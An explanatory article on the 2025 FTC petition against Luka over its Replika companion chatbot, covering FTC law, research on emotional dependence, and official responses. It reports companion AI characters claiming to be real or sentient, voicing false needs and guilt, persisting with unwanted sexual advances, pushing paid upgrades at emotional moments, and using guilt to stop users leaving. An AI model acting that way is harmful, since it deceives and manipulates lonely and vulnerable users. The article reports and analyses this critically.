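# Replika in the United States: the 2025 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and the company's leadership after Eugenia Kuyda

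## Replika, the groups that complained, and what an FTC complaint is

Replika is a companion chatbot, a program designed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user rather than for tasks such as writing or search. Each user creates one AI character, chooses its looks, and talks to it by text, voice or video. Luka, Inc., a San Francisco company, released the app in 2017 and still owns it. On 28 January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka. They said that its marketing was deceptive and that the app's design fosters emotional dependence, meaning attachment so strong that the user finds it hard to stop or is harmed by continuing. In the same year, the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, handed over the role of chief executive to Dmytro Klochko.

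### The app and how it earns money

Kuyda, a journalist born in Moscow, co-founded Luka around 2012. Its main product was then a chatbot that recommended restaurants. After a friend died in 2015, she turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot, and by her account that experiment grew into Replika, which opened to the public in November 2017. She hoped it would give lonely people a supportive friend who was always there, according to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the TIME article that broke the news of the complaint.

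Replika has changed somewhat since the groups complained about it. In early 2025, according to Chow, a Replika character would make up a family and relationship history for itself and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and memories. In 2026 Luka launched Replika 2.0, which Replika's website calls the first full rebuild of the platform, with 3D avatars, video calls and a new memory system. Replika's App Store listing in June 2026 also advertised check-ins that the character starts by itself. The app was listed under Health & Fitness and rated 18+.

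Luka offers a limited version of Replika for free and charges for the rest. *Replika AI Companion*, an entry in an online software directory that checked US prices on 3 December 2026, listed the free allowance as around 100 messages, one short voice call and a few selfies from the character. The Plus plan, at $79.99 a year, removed the cap on chat and added full memory, and Max, at $89.99, offered more call time and selfies. According to Replika's help pages, which use the name Replika Pro instead, subscribers can set the relationship to "Romantic Partner", see messages and photos without blurring (including romantic selfies), and roleplay during calls.

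Romance has been a paid feature for years. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, noted that users could pay to upgrade their relationship status. In early 2023, a year of the full version cost about $70. Luka therefore often makes a sale when a user wants a closer relationship with the chatbot. Many apps lawfully charge for their best features, but the timing of Luka's sales explains why the groups treated the app's emotional design and its sales technique as one subject.

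### How many people use it

Published figures for Replika's users run from 2 million to more than 42 million. Most of the spread comes from what each figure counts.

The smaller number counts only active users. In July 2023 the company said it had 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). Eleven months later, *AI chatbots are stereotyped as for lonely men* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2024) gave the same two numbers but dropped the word "active", which makes 2 million look like the whole user base. On those figures, one active user in four was paying. By a rough calculation, if every subscriber had paid the $70 list price, Luka would have taken in about $35 million a year before discounts and the app stores' commission.

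Replika's large user numbers appear to be running totals of everyone who has ever signed up. Replika reached 10 million users in January 2023, and Kuyda put the total above 30 million in August 2024. MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) still reported "over 30 million" in February 2026, after other coverage had moved past 40 million. In June 2026, *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026) cited the company's figure of more than 42 million and specified that these were registered users. Replika's website claims the same 42 million "users worldwide" without defining "users", and it gives no current count of active users or subscribers alongside that figure. A count of registrations does not fall when people leave, so it cannot show how many still talk to a Replika.

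### The removal of erotic chat in 2023

In February 2023, two years before the complaint, Italy's data protection authority barred Luka from using the data of people in Italy, citing risks to emotionally vulnerable users and the exposure of minors to sexual conversation. Within days Luka removed erotic chat from the app, and the reaction showed how attached some users were. Kuyda said the company had never meant Replika for erotic chat. Users replied that Luka had drawn them in with sexually suggestive advertisements.

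Many users took the change as an injury to someone they knew. The blogger giovanh (2023), in *replika your money or your wife*, called it an "AI lobotomy" and argued that the characters were closer to living pets than to digital ones. The post also complained that people who had bought a year's subscription in January lost in February what they had paid for, and that Luka gave no automatic refunds, so each customer had to dispute the charge with Apple. In March 2023 Luka restored erotic chat for users who had joined before February, but not for newer ones.

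Luka's representatives said that explicit chats had made up only 5% of conversations, yet according to another figure, 60% of paying users described their relationship with the chatbot as romantic. Both figures can be right, because sex may take up few of the messages in a relationship and still matter a good deal to the person paying for it. The protest is good evidence that some customers were deeply attached, but poor evidence of how many, since users who weren't bothered had no reason to post about it.

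### The three groups

The Young People's Alliance is a youth-run nonprofit from North Carolina. Its executive director, Sam Hiner, founded it in 2022 and spent much of his free time as a student at UNC Chapel Hill lobbying state legislators about the harms of social media, according to *Sam Hiner*, a profile on the Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights site. The group backed limits on using algorithms to target content at minors. It describes its policy work as bipartisan, but InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of the group, says it began in opposition to Republican initiatives in the state. Hiner told Chow that companion chatbots could worsen loneliness among young people, and that he hoped the complaint would push the government to rein in the companies that make them.

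Encode is older and broader. According to the website of Encode Justice, the group's earlier name, Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020 as a 15-year-old high school student to campaign against a California ballot measure on the use of algorithms in the justice system. Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur, writes that by 2026 it was leading a coalition that included family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode was interested in how companies sell companion chatbots. In its *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression* (2025), Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, objected to products "marketed as emotion cure-alls".

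The lawyers in the alliance came from the Tech Justice Law Project, which Meetali Jain founded in 2023. In October 2024 the project helped Megan Garcia bring one of the first wrongful death suits against a chatbot company. Her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intimate conversation with a character on Character.AI, a rival service. According to Tech Justice Law, the defendants are the developer, Character Technologies, two of its executives, and Google, which Garcia accuses of helping to develop and finance the product. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, according to New India Abroad's *Meetali Jain leads landmark case against Google AI firm after teens death*. By then, the Young People's Alliance and Encode had filed a brief supporting Garcia.

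Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* presents the Replika filing as a continuation of Garcia's lawsuit, with the same objection to human-like design that deepens young people's dependency. Garcia has to prove that a specific product contributed to a death, whereas a complaint to the FTC needs no injured client and can challenge an advertisement that has not yet harmed anyone.

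The groups also had a tactical reason for going to the FTC. According to Chow, they would have preferred Congress to write a law for companion chatbots, perhaps one that gave companies a duty of loyalty to their users, but the prospects for AI legislation looked poor. The FTC already had rules on deceptive advertising and manipulative design that it could apply at once.

### What happens to a petition

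American lawyers use "complaint" for two very different documents. One starts a legal case. The FTC and the State of California filed a complaint of this kind, FTC's *NGL Complaint* (2024), in federal court in Los Angeles in July 2024. The Department of Justice filed another, on referral from the FTC, against the operator of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, over messages from fake "people" and misleading subscription offers, among other things. The defendant has to answer such a complaint, and a judge can order the defendant to change its conduct.

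The complaint against Luka is of the other kind. It is a complaint and petition for investigation, and Encode cites 16 CFR § 2.2, a section of the FTC's procedural rules, as its legal basis. Under that section, anyone may write to the agency, name a company, describe the suspected violation and attach any evidence they have. Petitioners do not have to show that the company harmed them. They do not become a party to any resulting case, and the FTC does not have to investigate or reply.

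If the agency's staff take up a petition, they can demand documents and testimony from the company. The commissioners then vote on whether they have "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law. The FTC brings a case of its own only after such a vote, and it may instead settle or drop the matter.

FTC investigations are normally not public. But twelve days before the groups filed, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's "My AI" chatbot to the Department of Justice, saying that publicity was in the public interest. Even then, it gave no details of its investigation, according to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025). When two children's groups petitioned against the gaming platform Roblox, the agency declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Fairplay and NCSE ask the FTC to investigate Roblox over child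 safety*. Silence after a petition is therefore weak evidence either way, because the agency could have discarded the petition or be halfway through an inquiry.

### The law the FTC would apply

The groups had no federal statute on companion chatbots to rely on, so they used Section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 45), which generally bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC had already used Section 5 against AI products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in an FTC statement announcing a group of such cases in 2024 that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

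Deception has three elements, which the agency set out in a policy statement of 1983:

- There is a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive, or that anyone in fact fell for it.
- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. Where a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, so an advertisement directed at lonely or depressed people has to be fair to them.
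- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency presumes this for claims about health.

Unfairness is a separate charge that does not require a false statement. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

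Each of these is open to argument for a companion chatbot. Lost money and risks to health count as injury, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional impact does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A petitioner who alleges emotional dependence therefore has to tie it to something more concrete, such as spending or a decline in mental health. Luka could answer that an adult can always close the app, though the petitioner could reply that dependence makes that hard. Luka could also point to users who say the chatbot helped them, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit against the harm.

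An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before publishing it, and for health claims the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In 2022 guidance that covers health apps, the FTC said this will generally mean randomized controlled trials in people. Customer praise does not meet the standard, and a survey that finds less loneliness among users usually cannot show that the app was the cause. A promise to treat anxiety or depression is clearly a health claim, but a promise of company for the lonely is harder to classify. The less medical a promise sounds, the more flexibility the advertiser has in the kind of evidence it needs.

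The last piece of law, an FTC rule banning fake reviews and testimonials, was new when the groups filed. It took effect on 21 October 2024 and covers reviews and testimonials attributed to people who do not exist. A business violates the rule by spreading a testimonial about its own product that it knew or should have known was fake. A court can impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, whereas a first breach of Section 5 alone normally carries no civil penalty. The rule is not retroactive, so whether it applies to any invented testimonial in Luka's advertising would depend largely on when the advertisement ran.

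## What the complaint alleged, and the evidence for it

The groups accused Luka of misleading people into downloading Replika, then keeping them there with a design that played on their feelings, and charging them for more. The public accounts of the complaint, which come from the groups' announcements and from Chow, describe Luka's advertisements but don't reproduce them. Researchers had separately collected some of Luka's marketing, which includes the kind of material the groups objected to.

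### The advertising

The groups objected mainly to Luka's promises about mental health. According to Tech Justice Law Project, Luka targeted vulnerable people with promises of therapeutic and emotional benefits that had no clinical validation. Adam Billen of Encode said that Luka promised a "professional girlfriend and therapist" that would cure users' loneliness and treat their mental illness.

Those are Billen's words, and the marketing that researchers recorded was more carefully worded. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) quoted Replika's App Store description as of July 2022. In it, the company addressed people "going through depression, anxiety, or a rough patch" and told them that Replika would always listen, "because it genuinely cares about you". The description named two medical conditions but offered companionship rather than treatment. The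 FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression, so it could still find an implied health claim, particularly as Replika also offered "coaching" for grief and difficult emotions at the time.

Other advertisements presented Replika as affectionate. Members of Laestadius's team received two on Instagram in 2022. In one, a Replika character was grateful for the chance to support its user, and in the other it texted a selfie and said it would dream about them. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) reproduced three Facebook advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies. Facebook's public ad database listed Replika as the payer. These Facebook advertisements seem inconsistent with Kuyda's statement, a year earlier, that the company had never meant the app for erotic chat. But they make no medical promise, so they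 provide little support for the health allegation.

The groups also objected to claims about how well Replika teaches languages and what its financial coaching achieves. These claims would be easier to test than claims about companionship, because the FTC could ask Luka for evidence that users learned a language or managed their money better. The allegation that Luka's advertisements misstated scientific studies would also be easier to test, because anyone could compare the advertisements with the studies, but the groups did not identify the studies in their announcement.

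The most damaging allegation about the advertising is probably that Luka used fake testimonials. Tech Justice Law Project said that Luka ran praise from users who did not exist, and added real people's details, such as their social media handles, to make it look genuine. If that is true, the FTC could ask the owners of those handles whether they wrote the testimonials. Saying that the speakers were AI characters would not help Luka either. According to *Advertising and Marketing 2025*, a guide to advertising law (Vittone, 2025), advertisers must make sure that consumers do not mistake a synthetic character's endorsement for a real customer's experience. The groups' announcement includes no example of a fake testimonial, so this remains an accusation.

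Finally, the groups said that several of the advertisements were aimed at teenagers, and that Replika was popular with teenagers despite its age check. Hiner told Chow that many teenagers got around the app's safeguards. Google Play reviews provide some independent evidence of underage use. Among 800 that complained of sexual harassment by Replika, Namvarpour and colleagues found 21 whose writers said they were minors, including one who claimed to be in elementary school. These reviews don't show that Luka advertised to minors. The advertisements themselves and the age settings Luka chose when it bought them would be better evidence of that.

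### The design

Chow notes that most major chatbots, such as Claude and ChatGPT, remind users that they are not human. Replika's characters instead had invented pasts and diaries, and Luka boasted in its advertisements that users forget they are talking to an AI. The groups argued that this human-like design deceives people into forming unhealthy attachments to a commercial product.

The characters' messages could be more misleading than the diaries. Laestadius and colleagues found Reddit posts in which users described a Replika calling itself "real" and "alive", or answering "I might be" when asked if it was sentient. Characters also told users that they felt lonely and missed them when the users were away from the app.

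Many users know that they are talking to software. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, describes people who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. One Reddit user in Laestadius's study wrote both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other. The groups therefore have a better case if they argue that users falsely believe the character has feelings and needs them, rather than that it is human.

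Hiner also accused Luka of "love-bombing", which means showering someone with affection early in a relationship to gain a hold over them. Chow cites a 2023 study in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* as support. In Chow's summary, Replika characters tried to speed up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Chow doesn't say how many people the researchers studied or how they measured attachment. Hiner's claim that Luka wanted to get users hooked is about the company's motives, and internal documents would be better evidence of those than a study of the characters' behavior.

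According to Chow, the groups alleged that a character would send a blurred "romantic" image, and that clicking it opened a pop-up advertising the premium version. They also alleged that characters suggested upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. In a LinkedIn post, Encode argued that Luka designed its paid features, including deeper romance and intimate images on demand, to profit from users' dependence.

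Customers had made similar complaints. Namvarpour and colleagues found that 93 of the 800 reviews described the chatbot starting a romantic or sexual conversation and then offering a subscription to continue it. They coded 106 reviews as describing unwanted exchanges of photos, and some of these mentioned a blurred image followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. One reviewer wrote that at the seventh message of their first conversation, the character offered blurred lingerie pictures because it "missed me".

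### The blurred image under Section 5

Suppose a user of the free version has been chatting with a character as a friend. The character says it misses them and sends a blurred picture. When they tap it, a page offers them a year's subscription. Would this be a deceptive or unfair practice?

In a deception claim, materiality is the easy element to prove. The picture is meant to make people consider buying, and Luka presumably has records of how many do.

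If subscribers do get to see the picture, Luka has delivered what it offered, so the FTC would have to argue that the message is misleading because it looks like a personal gesture but is an automated sales pitch. The agency has long treated disguised advertisements as deceptive. Under its policy, a misleading first approach can also break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying, so the price on the payment page would not necessarily protect Luka from liability.

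Luka's best defense would be that the picture would not mislead a reasonable consumer. An adult who has installed an AI app knows that no person sent it, and may immediately recognize it as a sales tactic. This makes the case weaker than the FTC's case over Sendit, where users allegedly received fake messages that seemed to come from real people. The FTC could reply that Luka aims its advertising at lonely people, who may know the character is software and still take the message as affection.

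The FTC has pursued companies over how they win subscribers. Match Group, the owner of Match.com and OkCupid, agreed in August 2025 to pay $14 million to settle FTC accusations of deceptive advertising, misleading people into buying subscriptions, unfair billing and obstructive cancellation, according to the National Law Review. But the agency first made those accusations in 2019, and the settlement would not bind a court in a case about Replika.

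Unfairness would be harder to prove than deception. The price of a subscription is a loss, and the FTC can add up small losses across many customers, but someone who wanted the pictures and received them has not obviously lost anything. An unwanted sexual picture may upset someone, but distress alone does not ordinarily count as an injury. Users can also avoid paying by closing the page.

Users may have less control over whether the picture arrives. In 85 of the reviews, users said that Replika's safety measures had failed. Some had chosen a non-romantic role for the character, such as brother or mentor, but it made advances anyway. The weighing of benefits also favors the FTC, because Luka could sell the same pictures through a clearly labeled button, and customers gain little from having the offer presented as affection.

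A common objection is that free apps make their money this way. Alex (2026), a Replika user, complains in the blog post *Replika Controversy 2026* that the groups treated standard design "as if it were uniquely evil", and compares the blurred images to paid content on Spotify, Tinder and Duolingo. A common practice can still be illegal, but familiarity helps Luka, since people who have seen many teasers of this kind are less likely to be misled by one.

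Alex still thinks the timing of Replika's prompts is a problem, because an offer made during an emotional crisis reaches someone far more vulnerable than a Duolingo user who has missed a lesson. This seems right, and it suggests that the prompts at emotionally charged moments are a better target for the FTC than the blurring. They are also harder to document, because investigators would need conversation logs to see when the prompts appeared and what triggered them.

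### Research on emotional dependence before the complaint

The groups said Replika's design caused mental, financial and social harm, especially to young and neurodivergent people. When they filed, the studies of dependence among Replika's users were mostly small and drew on people who had chosen to talk about the app.

*Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, a 2022 paper by Xie and Pentina, reported on interviews with 14 Replika users. The two researchers messaged 42 people who had recently posted in a Replika community on Reddit, and 12 agreed to take part. They also interviewed themselves about using the app, which may account for the other two. Nine of the 14 felt some attachment. Four of those nine called themselves deeply connected or even addicted, and one man said the hours he spent with his chatbot had harmed his real life.

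Xie and Pentina explained this with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe how a frightened child seeks out a parent. Most of their interviewees had downloaded Replika because they were lonely, many of them during the pandemic. The chatbot comforted them and was always available, so they returned to it whenever they were distressed. But one man lost interest in his Replika and became rude to it once social distancing rules relaxed. Another had built up two characters over three months and felt no connection to either, because they were "merely programs".

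Chow describes this research as showing that users were becoming "deeply connected or addicted", which is accurate for four people. Xie and Pentina called the work a pilot and said that the sample was small and did not fully represent Replika's users.

Laestadius and colleagues searched Replika's Reddit community for terms such as "depression", "lonely" and "suicidal". After removing irrelevant results, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, dated June 2017 to April 2021. They counted 218 posts that described negative or potentially harmful experiences and 144 that described positive ones, with some posts in both groups.

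The study argued that emotional dependence on Replika differs from ordinary overuse of a phone or a game because users believed that the chatbot needed them. One user felt guilty about neglecting a Replika and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another said that a Replika "began to cry" when it heard that the user planned to delete it. This is the most useful part of the study for the groups because it connects the harm to something Luka could change, which is that the chatbot expresses needs it does not have.

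The study also links dependence on Replika to money, which would matter to the FTC. According to users, Luka moved many free features into the paid plan in late 2020. Several people wrote that they were struggling because they could not afford the plan, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Users also posted screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, eating disorders or violence.

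Some of the evidence is more favorable to Replika. Several suicidal users said that talking to it had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found the app, which counts against the idea that Replika caused their loneliness. Laestadius and colleagues concluded that the same human-like behavior produced both the comfort and the harm, and were not sure a developer could remove one without the other.

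The figures of 218 and 144 come from posts the researchers found by searching a Replika forum for words associated with mental illness and distress. The forum attracts people interested enough in Replika to post about it, and contented users who never wrote about their mental health could not appear in the sample. The figures therefore do not show that Replika harms more people than it helps. Most posts were single snapshots, so the researchers could not follow anyone over time to see whether the app had changed them. Xie and Pentina also recruited from Reddit, so the two studies are not fully independent. Together they are good evidence that severe dependence on Replika occurs, but they cannot show how common it is.

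### Studies published after the complaint

Two papers from 2025 gave the groups' allegations more support, although neither was available when they filed.

Namvarpour and colleagues published their analysis of app reviews in April 2025. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from Google Play, written between September 2017 and October 2023. After discarding very short and very long reviews, they used software to pick out 35,105 with negative sentiment. An OpenAI model then flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers rejected 240, leaving 800. The readers did not check all the reviews the model had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

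The most common specific complaint, in 177 reviews, was that the chatbot persisted with sexual advances after the user objected. Another 317 reviews were too vague to classify. The 800 reviews make up about 0.5% of all those collected, and the highest monthly share was 2.97%.

People with a grievance are more likely to write a review, as the researchers acknowledge. The reviews are also unverified, and some were plainly wrong about the technology, such as those claiming that employees were typing the replies. The timing of the complaints is more informative than their total. They surged around September 2022, when Luka let characters send selfies, and peaked that December, when it extended erotic selfies to male characters. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content in early 2023. Press coverage may also have affected the numbers, but the pattern suggests that Luka's product decisions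 strongly influenced how often users felt harassed.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) relied less on what users chose to report and tested what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. An AI model posed as the user on six popular apps, including Replika, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then said goodbye. Across 1,200 goodbyes, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Some used guilt ("You're leaving already?"). Others used curiosity, such as offering to show the user a new selfie, which is similar to the blurred image in the complaint.

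The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults in simulated chats. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, so a company using these tactics might lose customers in the long run.

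The study supports the claim that a chatbot's design can override someone's intention to leave more strongly than the posts and reviews do, because the researchers controlled which replies people saw. It applies less directly to Luka. The 37% combines results from several companies' apps, so it is not a rate for Replika, and the people in the experiments were not talking to a companion they had known for months. The study also measured extra messages and minutes, not the lost money or damaged health that an unfairness case would need.

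## How Luka and US authorities responded

Luka did not reply to Chow's several requests for comment before TIME published the story, and it appears to have made no statement about the complaint since then to the press, users or regulators. It had no duty to respond to a petition.

### Kuyda's defense of Replika

The closest thing to a defense is an interview with Kuyda that MindSite News published in February 2026. The German reporter Tasnim Rödder had met her in San Francisco in October 2025, when Kuyda no longer ran Luka but still advised it. The published interview does not mention the complaint, but it covers many of the same issues.

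In an interview, Kuyda said people need someone who is constantly there and helps them make good decisions, and that one could think of Replika "as a therapist, friend and partner all in one". Encode's Adam Billen had accused Luka of promising almost exactly that. Although Kuyda's remark was not advertising, it will make it harder for Luka to argue that it only ever offered companionship.

She also said that Replika doesn't need to pass as human. "It tells you it's an AI," she said, adding that people have deep relationships with dogs and cats too. This answers the charge that users mistake the character for a person, but not the charge that the character pretends to have feelings.

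Kuyda compared companion apps to a knife, which can be used to kill someone or make a salad, and said that studies finding negative effects were "maybe" partly right. She agreed that responsibility lies with founders, not users, but argued that people were lonely before companion apps existed and that the apps could help. When Rödder asked how she could rule out a suicide like Sewell Setzer's, she said that Luka could not guarantee that one would never happen, that nothing like it had happened with Replika so far, and that the models had become better at recognizing danger.

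She had said something similar to the Washington Post in 2024, in a remark that Chow quotes, when she argued that no company can "account for every single possible thing that people say in chat". That is a fair point about a language model's strange replies, but it doesn't apply to the blurred pictures and upgrade prompts in the complaint, because a company has to build a payment page deliberately.

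Rödder pointed out that new users only have to state their age, not prove it. Kuyda replied that most users are over 30 and many over 40, that people do not want to show identification, and that Luka would then have to store government documents alongside extremely sensitive data. The privacy worry is reasonable, although an outside age-checking service could confirm that someone is an adult without passing the document to Luka. The point about older users is weaker, because minors who lie about their age would not show up in figures based on stated ages, and an app with mostly middle-aged users can still have many teenagers.

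Kuyda said that, as far as the company knew, only a small number of people used Replika for romantic relationships. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure that 60% of paying users described their relationship as romantic. On Luka's 2023 numbers, that would be 300,000 people, or 15% of active users. Rödder suggested that charging for intimacy might tie users more closely to the app. Kuyda answered, "If it helps you feel better – why not?"

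She disliked the idea of a law on companion chatbots, which California was about to adopt. She said the industry should set its own standards with help from researchers, and that regulation can only "ban things". She named no existing standard and did not say who would enforce one.

### The study Kuyda cited

Kuyda's most important factual claim was that "a study we did with Harvard", published in *Nature*, shows that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. She did not name the study. The closest match is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), but all four authors were at Stanford, and the paper appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a specialist journal from the publisher of *Nature*. A Stanford grant funded the study, according to an *Author Correction* published the following month.

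If she meant the Stanford paper, she overstated its findings. She may have meant another paper or confused two papers. De Freitas, whose experiments tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes, works at Harvard Business School and has also published research on whether chatbots relieve loneliness.

In late 2021 the Stanford team emailed people at random from a list of Replika users. They surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month and gave each a $20 gift card. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. The researchers measured loneliness only once and surveyed only Replika users, including those in the paper's "comparison group". The survey therefore can't show whether loneliness went down or whether lonely students had been drawn to Replika in the first place.

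The more striking finding is that 30 students, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said the chatbot had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for this at least once. These statements deserve some weight, because the researchers did not prompt them and because even a few prevented suicides would be a large benefit. But nobody can check the students' accounts of what would otherwise have happened. The survey also left out anyone who had stopped using Replika within a month, and it could not reach anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues wrote that selection bias made further study necessary before drawing conclusions.

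Other results also favor Luka. About 63% of the students described at least one benefit, such as having someone to talk to or handling stress better. The groups had alleged that Replika displaces human relationships. Among students outside the group of 30, 23% said it had stimulated their contact with other people and 8% said it had displaced it, while the remaining 69% did not say either way. Few students complained. One felt dependent on Replika, five objected that paid upgrades could make support unaffordable, and two disliked its sexual conversations.

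However, Replika was a different product in late 2021. According to the paper, Luka had not programmed it to initiate therapeutic or intimate relationships at the time, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Complaints about unwanted sexual advances surged a year later. Good results from 2021 are therefore weak evidence about the app that the groups complained about in 2025.

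Later writers have sometimes left out these limits. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, describes the 3% as a share of "Replika users", but it is a share of the students who answered the survey. The review also cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

There is no public evidence that any of Luka's advertisements made the claim in Kuyda's sentence. If one had, the FTC would have had good grounds to challenge it, since a survey without a control group is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

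### Official letters and inquiries in 2025

Two Democratic senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, were the first US officials known to have written to Luka after the complaint. On 2 April 2025 they sent letters to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai and Replika. A press release from Welch's office, *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), mentioned that Chai and Replika had recently faced consumer protection complaints, so the groups' filing may have helped prompt the letter to Luka.

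The senators asked what safety measures each company had used, what research it had on whether they worked, who led its safety team, and how its training data affected users' chances of seeing age-inappropriate content. As members of the minority party, the two senators could not compel the companies to answer. Character.AI said it was in contact with both senators' offices. Luka did not immediately respond to questions from the press, according to CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025).

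Italy's data protection authority, which had stronger powers, fined Luka €5 million under European privacy law on 10 April 2025, according to the official summary reposted by Dissent (2025), in *AI*. Kuyda told Rödder that the matter "has been resolved" and mainly concerned simple things such as an age gate, but the decision also cites rules on the lawful use of personal data and on what companies must tell users.

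On 25 August the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to a dozen AI companies. Their letter (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025) lists "Luka Inc." and "Replika" at different San Francisco addresses, as though they were separate companies. The attorneys general were reacting to internal documents in which Meta had approved romantic roleplay with children. They did not accuse Replika of anything specific, ask any questions or set a deadline, but they warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The warning had some force because state attorneys general can sue under their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC.

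In September 2025, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to Luka (FTC, 2025). These orders demand information for a study of an industry and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The commissioners voted 3-0 for the study, which focused on children and teenagers. Several of its questions could have come from the complaint, such as how companies make money from engagement, how they develop characters and what their advertising tells users. The announcement did not explain how the agency chose the companies, though Replika's adults-only rating may be one reason it left out Luka. Tech Justice Law Project, which had complained about Luka, welcomed the inquiry despite the omission.

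Child protection was also the most likely route to action under the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, who had replaced Lina Khan days before the groups filed. As a commissioner in September 2024, Ferguson had argued that regulators should not consider the emotional harm of targeted advertising and should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses", according to Chow. That view is discouraging for petitioners mainly concerned about emotional dependence in adults. The claims about fake testimonials and unsupported health benefits do not depend on emotional harm, so they would probably have had a better chance with Ferguson.

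Luka received two more rounds of letters in December 2025. This time 42 attorneys general asked Luka and other companies to commit to a long list of safeguards by 16 January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General to Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI* (2025). One of their concerns was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. This is closer to the FTC complaint than the concerns in the August letter were.

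The same month, two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote to Luka and seven other companies. They asked for regular safety disclosures and long-term research into how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). The senators sought 11 commitments in all, including disclosure of whether a company uses people's chats for targeted advertising. Four of the eight companies, including Luka, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News report.

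### The FTC and the Senate in 2026

In February 2026, some senators turned their attention from children to older adults. Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to examine how companion products affect older people at risk. They described a man, weakened by a stroke, whose AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet.

On 29 July Gillibrand and Senator Mark Kelly wrote to Luka and eight other companies. They asked how each company tests its companion products and whether it tracks hospitalizations, financial losses and deaths, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026). They also asked whether outside researchers can access data. This letter is the most useful of all the letters for judging the complaint, because Luka's own records could show how often serious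 harm occurs. Luka does not appear to have published a reply to this or any of the earlier letters.

The FTC's study was still unfinished in June 2026. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the report would give legislators empirical evidence about companion chatbots and inform the agency's enforcement, but he signaled that the FTC would be cautious at first.

On 30 September the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) described, as background, recent cases in which AI agents had broken into outside websites. Those cases have little to do with companion chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) pointed out that neither CBS nor ABC named every company under investigation. Luka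 could be one of the unnamed companies, but nothing published so far suggests that it is.

As of December 2026, 22 months after the groups filed their complaint, the FTC has not publicly rejected it or announced any investigation, lawsuit or settlement involving Luka.

### What California and New York now require

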